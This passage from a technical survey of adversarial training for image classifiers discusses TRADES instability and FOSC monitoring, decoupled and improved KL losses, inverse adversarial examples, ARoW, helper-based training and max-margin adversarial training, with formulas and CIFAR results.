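A low $\beta$, small batches and a high learning rate all make this failure more likely. With $\beta = 3$ and a batch size of 128, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of failed runs from ten to zero. Having more classes also seems to raise the risk, since only one run in six failed on CIFAR-10 at $\beta = 1$ and a batch size of 256. On CIFAR-100, all three $\beta = 1$ runs failed even with a schedule that lowered the learning rate during training. Their accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

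These counts do not cast doubt on the main result of the TRADES paper. The network behind that result used $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10, and the gap between its PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is three points, which is typical. The results in the top rows of the original sweep are less certain, because those networks combined a low $\beta$ with a batch size of 128 and were tested only with PGD-20.

Li and colleagues followed one unstable run closely. At epoch 102, the gradient of the divergence term began to spike, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. Around the same time, the gap between training accuracy on clean and perturbed images collapsed, and in some epochs the network did better on the perturbed images, which means the attack was failing. They interpret this as overfitting to the TRADES attack, in which the network reaches weights where a ten-step search fails to find a large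 divergence even though large divergences exist. TRADES may leave more room for this kind of solution than standard adversarial training does, because both outputs can move, whereas standard adversarial training uses the label as a fixed target. The evidence is mostly correlational. If the divergence term causes the instability, one would also expect a heavier penalty to make it worse, but the counts show the opposite.

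To detect the problem during training, they compute a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image at which PGD stopped and $g$ the gradient of the loss there. Then

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \max_{\delta \in S}\,\langle x + \delta - x^{(k)},\, g\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^{(k)} - x,\, g\rangle$$

FOSC is how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear. For a single pixel with a budget of 8 and a gradient of 0.5, FOSC is 0 if the attack ended at $+8$, where a linear loss is highest, and 8 if it ended at $-8$. A high value means that PGD has not converged. In unstable runs, FOSC jumped sharply within an epoch while PGD-10 accuracy barely changed. The average cosine similarity between the gradient signs at different steps of the attack also changed abruptly at the same time. This is consistent with a jagged loss surface on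 which the attack keeps changing direction.

FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so it misses the kind of masking that very large logits cause. Running Square Attack on a sample of images covers both this case and the one FOSC detects, but takes more computation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness testing, still describes gradient masking as an evolving problem and finds no single procedure that handles every setting.

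Li and colleagues developed their fix after observing runs that recovered by themselves. In those runs, clean training accuracy dipped slightly and FOSC fell to nearly zero in the same epoch, perhaps because a difficult batch had pushed the weights out of a bad region. To trigger this recovery deliberately, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold at the end of an epoch. They also never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold. On seeds that had been unstable, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the 20.1% of regular runs. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, also the expected level. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing method for smoothing the loss surface, did not help.

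They conclude that plain TRADES should not be fully trusted as a baseline on multi-class problems without such a repair. Their counts support this for low values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 6$, the problem appeared in one run in ten at the smallest batch size and in none of the other settings they tried at a learning rate of 0.1. Most comparisons, including recent ones such as *SORA* (2026), use $\beta = 6$ with a ten-step search. Researchers need to check for the problem if they lower $\beta$ to regain clean accuracy or move to a data set with more classes.

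## The decoupled KL loss and other revisions of the divergence penalty

TRADES uses the network's own output on the clean image as the target for the perturbed one, and that target may be wrong. The penalty can also be larger when an attack fails than when it succeeds, and training can push the decision boundary further from the data than the perturbation budget requires. Researchers have revised the penalty to address each of these faults. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) first analyzes how the KL divergence affects a network during training.

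### The two halves of the KL divergence

A KL penalty acts on the network through both outputs. It moves the perturbed logits towards the clean ones and the clean logits towards the perturbed ones, and the two movements follow different rules. Write $z$ for the clean logits and $z'$ for the perturbed ones, with $\Delta_{ij} = z_i - z_j$ and $\Delta'_{ij} = z'_i - z'_j$ for the gaps between two classes. Then

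$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z'_i} = q_i - p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_i} = \sum_j p_i p_j\,(\Delta_{ij} - \Delta'_{ij})$$

The perturbed logits receive the gradient of a cross-entropy in which $p$ replaces the label. (Such a target is called a soft label, because it spreads its weight over several classes.) The clean logits receive the gradient of a squared error between the gaps, with weight $p_i p_j$ on each pair of classes. Cui and colleagues therefore write down a loss that contains exactly these two parts, the decoupled KL loss:

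$$L_{\mathrm{DKL}} = \frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{sg}(p_i p_j)\big(\Delta_{ij} - \mathrm{sg}(\Delta'_{ij})\big)^2 \;-\; \beta\sum_i \mathrm{sg}(p_i)\log q_i$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") marks a quantity treated as a constant during differentiation. The proof is a direct calculation in which the 4 cancels, because differentiating the square gives a factor of 2 and each pair of classes appears twice in the sum. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the gradients equal those of the KL divergence, and with both set to the TRADES weight, they equal those of the whole TRADES penalty.

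The decoupled loss has the same gradient as the KL divergence but a different value. For the image with logits 2, 1 and 0 before the attack and 1, 1.5 and 0 after it, the squared term is 0.22 and the cross-entropy term is 1.07, while the KL divergence is 0.24. Training is the same because the weight update uses only the gradient.

The same image shows where TRADES loses clean accuracy. The penalty's derivative with respect to the true class's logit is −0.33 on the perturbed image and +0.30 on the clean one. A gradient descent step on the penalty therefore raises that logit on the perturbed image and lowers it on the clean image by nearly as much. The cross-entropy on the clean image has a derivative of −0.33, which would raise the logit, but at $\beta = 6$ the penalty contributes +1.82. If the logits could move independently, the combined step would make the network less confident of a correct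 answer. In a real network they share weights, so this is a tendency that may not hold for a given image.

The two halves can also produce gradients of very different sizes. In a two-class example, the model might give the true class a probability of 0.99 on the clean image and 0.70 on the perturbed one. The gradient then has magnitude 0.29 on the perturbed logits but 0.04 on the clean ones, because the confident clean prediction makes the weight $p_i p_j$ only 0.0099. Cui and colleagues call this asymmetric optimisation.

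The decoupled KL paper's main concern about the KL loss comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to copy the outputs of a larger teacher. The teacher's weights are fixed, so the squared-error half of the loss has no effect on training. In adversarial training, both outputs come from the network being trained, so both halves are active and this is less of a problem.

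Cui and colleagues describe their result as the first exact relation between KL divergence, cross-entropy and squared error. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) had already shown a looser link in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*. They showed that minimizing KL comes closer to matching logits as the softmax temperature rises. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so raising it flattens the probabilities. They also found that squared error on the logits worked better than KL for distillation.

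### Improved and generalised KL

Cui and colleagues change the squared half in two ways. They remove the stop-gradient from $\Delta'$, so that the squared error also acts on the perturbed logits. In the running example this adds −0.30 to the −0.33 that the true class's logit already receives there. They also replace the weights $p_i p_j$, which come from a single image, with weights from the average output $\bar p_y$ over all training images of the true class $y$. The result is the improved KL loss:

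$$L_{\mathrm{IKL}} = \frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{i,j} \bar p_{y,i}\,\bar p_{y,j}\,(\Delta_{ij} - \Delta'_{ij})^2 \;-\; \beta\sum_i \mathrm{sg}(p_i)\log q_i$$

The averages are meant to help with misclassified images. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.10, wrong class A 0.85 and wrong class B 0.05. The weights for the pairs of classes are then 0.085 for the true class and A, 0.043 for A and B, and 0.005 for the true class and B. Most of the weight in the squared error therefore falls on pairs that include A, the class the network wrongly predicts. An average over the whole class is less likely to give a wrong class the highest probability. Storing the averages takes one row of numbers per class and adds almost no training time.

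Cui and colleagues tested the changes on CIFAR-100 with WRN-34-10. Their baseline is TRADES strengthened with adversarial weight perturbation and a budget that grows during training. *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) extends the method with an exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 on the weights. It also adds a row to the earlier paper's ablation, with smoothed weights from single images. All figures are percentages.

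| Penalty | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Decoupled KL, same gradients | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| Squared half acts on both outputs | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| As above, single-image weights with $\gamma = 0.4$ | 64.15 | 31.70 |
| As above, class-average weights with $\gamma = 0.4$ | 65.76 | 31.91 |

The top two rows should be identical in theory, so their differences of 0.33 points in clean accuracy and 0.09 in robust accuracy give a rough idea of the noise. Letting the squared half act on both outputs gains 0.22 points of robust accuracy over the decoupled loss and 0.13 over plain KL, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In distillation, the same change gained more than half a point, as expected if the squared half is otherwise missing.

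With the extra row, smoothing the weights accounts for 1.28 points of the main 1.49-point gain, and the class averages account for 0.21. The 2024 ablation goes directly from 30.42% to 31.91% and attributes the whole gain to the class averages. The averages matter more on clean images, where they add 1.6 points. The 2024 method also included smoothing, through a softmax temperature of 4 for the averages. At a temperature of 1, clean accuracy was 59.99%, nearly three points below the KL baseline, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.35%.

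In the running example, the largest of the three weights is 7.4 times the smallest, and smoothing with $\gamma = 0.4$ reduces this ratio to 2.2. Smoothing also increases every weight, since all of them are below 1. The weights for confident predictions grow by the largest factor, with a weight of 0.0099 becoming 0.158. Smoothing therefore restores much of the squared half for images on which KL gives it almost no weight. The experiments vary the exponent as follows, with class-average weights throughout.

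| $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67.99 | 66.69 | 65.80 | 65.76 | 63.57 |
| AutoAttack accuracy (%) | 30.98 | 31.23 | 31.59 | 31.91 | 31.80 |

The $\gamma = 0$ column is perhaps the most informative result in either paper. Every weight then equals 1, so the squared half becomes the squared distance between the clean and perturbed logits, after subtracting any shift common to all classes. Apart from that subtraction, it is the term Kannan and colleagues used in adversarial logit pairing. Combined with soft-label cross-entropy and a stronger training recipe, it beats the KL penalty by five points on clean images and 0.7 under AutoAttack. The probability weights built into KL therefore seem to do more harm than good here, at least in their original form.

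The exact size of the gain may not be reliable. The chosen loss has $\alpha/4 = 5$ and $\beta = 5$, so $\alpha$ is 20, four times the value that would match KL. Smoothing enlarges the squared half further, and the experiments don't separate the effect of flatter weights from that of a heavier term. In the sweeps over $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the temperature, AutoAttack accuracy always peaks at the setting used for the main results, so some of the advantage may come from selection. The adversarial-training results have no error bars.

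The clean accuracy is also uncertain. Alongside the 31.91% under AutoAttack, both papers report a clean accuracy of 65.76% in the main results but 63.40% in the tables on other attacks and budgets. The gain over the baseline's clean accuracy of 62.87% is therefore either about three points or about half a point.

The gain in robustness itself holds under AutoAttack. The revised loss improved accuracy over the KL baseline by 0.7 points under PGD-20 and 1.6 points under AutoAttack, whereas gradient masking would produce a larger gain under PGD-20. The revised loss also led at each of the six perturbation budgets tested, from 2/255 to 12/255. On CIFAR-10 it reached 84.80% clean and 57.09% AutoAttack accuracy, against 85.36% and 56.17% for adversarial weight perturbation alone, but that comparison changes the budget schedule along with the loss. The cleanest comparison replaces KL in an existing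 recipe that uses millions of generated training images, and it shows a gain of about half a point on each data set (see "How much the loss matters with more data and larger models").

Most of the adversarial-training results in the 2025 paper match those in the 2024 paper to two decimal places. The later version better explains why the loss works but adds very little robustness.

### Squared error and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

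Replacing the KL divergence is an older idea than decoupling it. Learnable boundary-guided adversarial training (LBGAT), published by a group led by Cui in 2021, trains a second network on clean images at the same time and uses its output as the target, with squared error in place of the KL divergence. The second network gives better guidance than the robust network's own clean output, but uses more memory and computation. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-34-10, LBGAT's published accuracy was 60.64% on clean images and 29.33% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is half a point higher than that of adversarial weight perturbation and well below that of the improved KL loss. Because LBGAT changes both the target and the distance measure, its result doesn't show which distance measure is better.

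Another candidate is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both outputs with their average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, whereas KL has no upper limit. For the running example, the JS divergence is 0.06. The limit keeps a few extreme images from dominating training. However, when the outputs are confident and contradict each other, the divergence is close to its limit, so its gradient almost disappears for the images with the worst disagreement.

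Cui and colleagues compared Jensen-Shannon, KL and improved KL divergence in distillation, on a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes. With a larger teacher, the student reached 47.82% accuracy under Jensen-Shannon, 48.31% under KL and 49.22% under improved KL. They suggest that Jensen-Shannon does worse because it lacks a cross-entropy term with the teacher's soft labels. This is weak evidence about adversarial training, where the target changes during training and an attacker chooses the inputs.

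### Inverse adversarial examples, for wrong clean predictions

Changing the distance measure does not change the target, which is still the network's output on the clean image. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on the clean image and 0.2 on the perturbed one. The divergence penalty falls to zero once the perturbed output reaches 0.4, even though the network still misclassifies the image. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* that such matching is unnecessary and may do harm. They ranked test images by how well an adversarially trained network performed on them without an attack, and split the ranking in half. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell faster on the half where the network had performed worse.

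Their remedy is to match a better version of the image. An inverse adversarial example is a copy that a small perturbation has made easier to classify. PGD can produce one if it steps down the loss instead of up:

$$\check x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\big(\check x^{(k)} - \alpha'\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{inv}}(\check x^{(k)}, y)\big)$$

The projection keeps the change within 4/255, half the attacker's usual budget. The loss $L_{\mathrm{inv}}$ is cross-entropy plus a term that keeps the network's internal features close to those of the clean image and far from those of the adversarial one. With $\check p$ for the output on the inverse example, the training loss is

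$$L = -\log q_y + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\check p\,\|\,q)$$

If the inverse perturbation raises the probability in the example from 0.4 to 0.7, the penalty now pulls the perturbed output across the decision boundary to the correct side. The cross-entropy term also changes from using the clean image, as in TRADES, to using the perturbed image, as in standard adversarial training.

A second PGD search for every image would take a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues let all images of a class share one inverse perturbation, which they improve by one step per batch. Later in training they also average the target over epochs, with nine tenths of the weight on the previous value, to reduce the effect of noisy predictions. The full method took 2.20 minutes per epoch with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.57 for TRADES.

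They trained ResNet-18 with several losses and tested each network with AutoAttack at 8/255. Helper-based training is a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, explained in the last part of this section. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.80 / 47.68 | 57.39 / 23.18 | 92.46 / 46.07 |
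| TRADES | 82.45 / 48.88 | 54.36 / 23.14 | 90.63 / 52.62 |
| Helper-based training | 84.86 / 48.85 | 58.73 / 23.34 | 92.06 / 52.06 |
| Inverse adversarial training | 85.01 / 49.11 | 59.55 / 25.73 | 93.28 / 52.45 |

Compared with TRADES, the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 2.4 points under PGD-20 but only 0.2 under AutoAttack, the stronger test. On SVHN the AutoAttack figure is slightly lower. On CIFAR-100, however, a gain of 2.6 points remains under AutoAttack. This fits the argument, since a network misclassifies many more clean images on that dataset and wrong targets should therefore do more damage. Clean accuracy improves more consistently, by 2.6 to 5.2 points.

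The CIFAR-10 ablation gives the central idea less support. The simplest inverse examples, one per image and without averaging, gave 83.97% clean and 48.33% AutoAttack accuracy, so they were less robust than TRADES. Sharing perturbations within a class raised clean accuracy to 85.19% but lowered robust accuracy to 47.63%. Averaging the target over epochs then raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points, and the feature term added a little more. Ordinary clean predictions could be averaged in the same way and used as the target, but the ablation has no such run, so it doesn't show how much the inverse examples themselves contribute.

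The robustness from inverse adversarial training is also concentrated within the training budget. A network trained this way at 8/255 did worse than TRADES against larger attacks. With training at 16/255, however, inverse adversarial training reached 21.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 18.7% for TRADES, with similar clean accuracy.

Dong and colleagues also added a less compute-intensive version to training with one-step attacks. This version computes the inverse perturbations in one epoch and then reuses them. With N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds strong noise before the step, it raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 48.24% to 49.84% and added nine seconds to each epoch. RS-FGSM, another one-step method, failed completely at 10/255, with zero robust accuracy both with and without the addition.

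### ARoW, a larger penalty where the attack succeeds

The KL penalty is 0.31 for the harmless fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.70, but only 0.24 for the successful attack on the image with logits 2, 1 and 0. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim reverse that order with anti-robust weighted regularisation (ARoW).

They derive the weight from a new bound on the robust error. Let $F(x)$ be the predicted class, $X^*$ a perturbed copy within the budget that receives a different prediction if any copy does, and $q$ the output on $X^*$. Then

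$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} \le R_{\mathrm{nat}} + \Pr\big[F(X) \ne F(X^*) \ \text{and}\ q_Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\big]$$

This argument differs from the TRADES argument in its condition on $q_Y$. When an attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, some other class has at least as much probability as the true class, so the true class can't have more than half. The condition therefore excludes no successful attacks (ties aside). It also removes some errors that the TRADES bound counts twice. If there are two classes and the clean image is misclassified, any perturbation that changes the answer corrects it. Then $q_Y$ is above one half and the second term doesn't count the image, so with two classes the bound exactly equals the robust error. With more classes, an attack can change one wrong answer to another, and the image is still counted twice.

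Yang and colleagues then replace each part with something differentiable:

1. Cross-entropy with label smoothing stands in for the natural error. Label smoothing moves a little of the label's weight from the true class to the others.
2. $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ stands in for the change of prediction.
3. $2(1 - q_y)$ stands in for the condition $q_y < \tfrac{1}{2}$. It exceeds 1 whenever the condition holds.

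With $\mathrm{LS}$ for the smoothed cross-entropy, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ARoW}} = \mathrm{LS}(p, y) + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1 - q_y)$$

For $\lambda = 1$, the penalty on the successful attack rises from 0.24 to 0.32, and the penalty on the harmless fall in confidence drops from 0.31 to 0.19. MART also multiplies the divergence by a weight, but it uses $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class on the clean image ("MART, extra weight on misclassified examples"). The two weights differ most when the network classifies the clean image correctly and confidently but misclassifies the attacked version. MART's weight is then close to zero, while ARoW's is large.

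The weight doesn't solve the problem that Dong and colleagues raised. When the two outputs are wrong in the same way, the weighted divergence is still zero, and only the clean cross-entropy can correct the prediction.

Yang and colleagues report that ARoW clearly beats TRADES and MART in both clean and robust accuracy, and that error rates become more even across classes. ARoW also adds label smoothing, so a fair test of how its weight affects robust accuracy needs label smoothing in the TRADES baseline too. AutoAttack results are especially important for a loss with a probability weight, because the MART network of Gowal and colleagues was ten points less accurate under stronger attacks than under PGD-20.

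### Helper examples, for margins wider than the budget

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced helper-based adversarial training in 2022 to address the loss of clean accuracy. They argue that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away than the perturbation budget requires. The excess margin may then include images that belong to the neighbouring class.

The method leaves the KL penalty alone and adds a term to limit its side effects. It doubles the perturbation that PGD found, which gives a helper image at $x + 2\delta$. If a pixel value of 100 became 108 under attack, it is 116 in the helper. The helper's label comes from a second network with ordinary training on clean images. That network classifies the adversarial image $x + \delta$, and its answer, $y^{\mathrm{pre}}$, is usually wrong if the perturbation fools it too. As Yang and colleagues write it, with $h$ for the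 output on the helper, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{HAT}} = -\log p_y + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(h, y^{\mathrm{pre}})$$

The penalty keeps the prediction fixed up to the edge of the perturbation budget, and the new term encourages it to change by the time the perturbation is twice as large, so the decision boundary should fall between the two. This works only if perturbations made for a different network also fool the ordinary network. When they don't, the helper example gets the true label, and the new term widens the margin it was supposed to limit.

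The results of Dong and colleagues support the claim, but they are not independent, because Moosavi-Dezfooli is an author of both papers. Compared with TRADES, helper-based training raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, 4.4 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on SVHN, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed within 0.6 points on all three. At larger budgets on CIFAR-10, the benefit shifted from clean accuracy to robustness. With training and testing at 10/255, clean accuracy was 0.3 points lower than with TRADES and AutoAttack accuracy was 1.6 points higher. An epoch took 4.02 minutes, more than 1.5 times as long as with TRADES, and the ordinary network has to be trained first.

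## Max-margin adversarial training, which enlarges the distance to the decision boundary

Standard adversarial training and TRADES attack every image with the same perturbation budget, although some images lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues posted in 2018 and presented at ICLR in 2020, gives each image its own budget. If the network classifies an image correctly, the algorithm perturbs the image just far enough to reach the boundary and lowers the loss there, which pushes the boundary away. If the network misclassifies the image, the input margin is already zero, and the algorithm trains on the clean version.

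The goal of max-margin adversarial training is a large average margin. A hard-margin support vector machine, the classic margin method, instead maximises the smallest margin in the training set.

### The gradient of the input margin

To enlarge a margin by gradient descent, the algorithm needs to know how the margin depends on the weights. The margin $d(x,y)$ is itself the result of a search, for the shortest perturbation that makes the network wrong. Write $\ell$ for the output margin with its sign reversed:

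$$\ell(\delta,\theta) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

This loss is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and zero on the decision boundary. Danskin's theorem doesn't apply here, because the set of perturbations that cause a misclassification changes with the network's weights.

The gradient still has a simple form. Let $\delta^*$ be the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary.

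1. No small step along the boundary makes $\delta^*$ shorter. The gradient of the distance must therefore point in the same direction as the gradient of the loss, so $\nabla\|\delta^*\| = \kappa\,\nabla_\delta \ell$ for some positive number $\kappa$.
2. When the weights change by $d\theta$, the nearest boundary point moves by $d\delta^*$ but stays on the boundary, where the loss is zero. The two effects on the loss must cancel: $\nabla_\theta \ell \cdot d\theta + \nabla_\delta \ell \cdot d\delta^* = 0$.
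3. The margin changes by $\nabla\|\delta^*\| \cdot d\delta^*$. By step 1 this equals $\kappa\,\nabla_\delta \ell \cdot d\delta^*$, and by step 2 it equals $-\kappa\,\nabla_\theta \ell \cdot d\theta$.

The result is

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x,y) = -\kappa\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\delta^*, \theta)$$

The movement of the boundary point has dropped out. To enlarge the margin, it is enough to find the nearest boundary point, hold it fixed, and lower the loss there. (The constant in the published proposition lacks the minus sign that the paper's own first-order condition implies.)

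For an image with a single pixel and the loss $\ell = 0.5\,\delta - 3$, with $\delta$ on the 0-to-255 scale, the loss reaches zero at $\delta = 6$, so the margin is 6. If an update lowers the whole line by 0.5, the loss at the old boundary point falls to −0.5 and the margin grows to 7. The factor $\kappa$ is one divided by the slope of the loss, or $1/0.5 = 2$, so lowering the loss by 0.5 increases the margin by 1.

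This derivation assumes that the loss and the norm are twice differentiable, which excludes many common networks and the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For networks with piecewise-linear (ReLU) units, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that some direction in weight space lowers the loss at $\delta^*$ and thereby increases the margin. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) later derived the gradient for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where $\kappa = 1/\|\nabla_\delta \ell(\delta^*,\theta)\|_1$.

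In practice MMA does not use $\ell$ itself, because its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes the lead. It replaces the maximum with a smooth version:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{soft}} = \log \sum_{i \ne y} e^{z_i} - z_y$$

This loss is zero exactly where the true class has probability $q_y = 1/2$. With ten classes, the true class can still lead by up to $\log 9$, about 2.2 logits, at such a point. The soft boundary therefore lies on the image's side of the real one, and the soft margin never exceeds the true margin. The gradient of the cross-entropy is $1 - q_y$ times the gradient of the soft loss. On the soft boundary that factor is one half for every image, so MMA can use ordinary cross-entropy there without changing the direction of any image's update.

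MMA leaves out $\kappa$. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.5 per pixel level at one image's boundary point and 0.1 at another's. The same fall in loss then moves the boundary five times as far for the second image. The exact gradient of the average margin would therefore give the second image five times the weight, but MMA weights the two equally.

### Lower and upper bounds under a fixed budget

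The same view of the boundary explains when standard adversarial training enlarges margins. Ding and colleagues prove that when an update lowers the highest value of $\ell$ within a fixed budget $\epsilon$, its effect depends on how $\epsilon$ compares with the image's current margin.

| Budget | What the update increases |
|---|---|
| Smaller than the margin | A lower bound on the margin |
| Equal to the margin | The margin itself |
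| Larger than the margin | An upper bound on the margin |

In the last case, training can reduce the loss while shrinking the margin. Suppose the budget is 8 and the loss along the attack direction is $0.5\,\delta - 2.5$, which gives a margin of 5 and a loss of 1.5 at the edge of the budget. If an update changes the loss to $0.25\,\delta - 1$, the loss at the edge falls to 1, so training appears to have made progress, but the margin shrinks to 4. The update instead increases the distance at which the loss reaches its old edge value of 1.5, from 8 to 10.

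A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee a larger margin either. An image's margin could drop from 12 to 10 while its bound rises from 8 to 8.7. But the margin still exceeds the perturbation budget, so the drop doesn't reduce robustness at that budget.

The theorem concerns $\ell$, and its extension to cross-entropy is approximate and covers only budgets up to the soft margin. It still suggests that training should start with small perturbations, because margins are small at first. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training with a budget of 24/255 reached only 10.9% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing. When Ding and colleagues increased the budget linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs, the same training reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

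### The training algorithm

MMA stores a perturbation length for every training image, starting from a small value. For each batch it then does the following:

1. Classify the clean images and separate the correct ones from the misclassified ones.
2. For each correct image, run PGD with the stored length as its budget. The search uses 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.
3. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and adjust only its length. If PGD changed the answer, look for the boundary between zero and the current length. If it did not, look between the current length and a maximum of 1.05 times the cap $d_{\max}$. Ten rounds of bisection, each of which halves the interval, locate the point where the soft loss crosses zero.
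4. Store the new length as the starting budget for the next epoch.
5. Update the weights with the loss below.

With $q$ for the output at the boundary point, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\mathrm{MMA}} = \begin{cases} -\log p_y & \text{if misclassified} \\ -\tfrac13 \log p_y - \tfrac23 \log q_y & \text{if correct, with a margin below } d_{\max} \\ -\tfrac13 \log p_y & \text{if correct, with a margin of } d_{\max} \text{ or more} \end{cases}$$

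The search only scales one direction, so even with perfect bisection it can overestimate the distance to the soft boundary, which may be closer in another direction.

The cap $d_{\max}$ stops training from enlarging margins that are already wide, which also limits the excess margin that helper-based training is designed to avoid. It is usually larger than the perturbation budget in standard adversarial training, because it is only an upper limit and not every image's margin has to reach it.

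Ding and colleagues added the clean term for correctly classified images to strengthen the attack, although it looks like a way to trade robustness for clean accuracy. Without it, the loss changed so little around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. One network trained without the term, with a cap of 32/255, had 53.7% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly, but 46.3% once the test included adversarial images made for other networks. With the term, the gap was 3.0 points instead of 7.4.

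The clean term has little effect on robustness at 8/255. Averaged over the two random seeds for that cap, it lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.6% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 46.6%. It helped more at larger budgets, raising robust accuracy by about two and a half points at 16/255.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues trained a medium-sized network, WRN-28-4, and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all 320 attacks. Ten attacks were 100-step PGD runs on the network itself, and the rest used adversarial images made to attack 31 other networks. The TRADES row is for the published WRN-34-10 network, which is larger. All figures are percentages.

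| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, budget 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 |
| Standard, budget 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56 | 66.92 | 46.89 | 29.83 | 16.55 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 |

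At 8/255, MMA gains less than a point over standard training with that budget. It helps more at larger budgets. With a cap of 32/255, it gains nearly seven points at 16/255 and loses less than one point of clean accuracy. MMA is also much less sensitive to its setting, which matters when the size of the attacks is unknown. Its clean accuracy changes by four points between the lowest and highest caps, whereas doubling the budget of standard training lowers clean accuracy by sixteen.

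On MNIST, per-image budgets clearly helped in the $\ell_2$ norm. With budgets capped at 4.0, MMA had 98.7% clean accuracy and 39.3% robust accuracy against perturbations of length 3.0. Standard adversarial training with a budget of 2.0 had the same clean accuracy but only 14.2% robust accuracy, and a budget of 3.0 gave 38.9% robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy to 97.1%. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, MMA's robust accuracy was 92.6% at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 85.2% at 0.4 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1). Standard adversarial training with a gradually increasing budget did slightly better, at 93.3% and 87.3%, so per-image budgets were unnecessary there.

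To check that MMA enlarges small margins, Ding and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05 under standard training with a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA with a cap of 3.0. They conclude that standard training fails to enlarge the margins of hard images. However, these shares are close to the two networks' error rates on clean test images (34.8% and 17.9%), so most of the small-margin images were probably just misclassified, and a budget of 2.5 is large enough to cause many such errors. The difference nearly disappears when the methods have similar clean accuracy. On 1,000 test images, the smallest successful perturbation had an average length of 1.03 for MMA with a cap of 2.0 and 1.01 for standard training with a budget of 1.0.

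These tests predate AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues later trained MMA and several other methods on WRN-28-10, a larger network, and tested them with AutoAttack. The last row shows their own method, DyART.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
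| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 35.74 | 20.79 |

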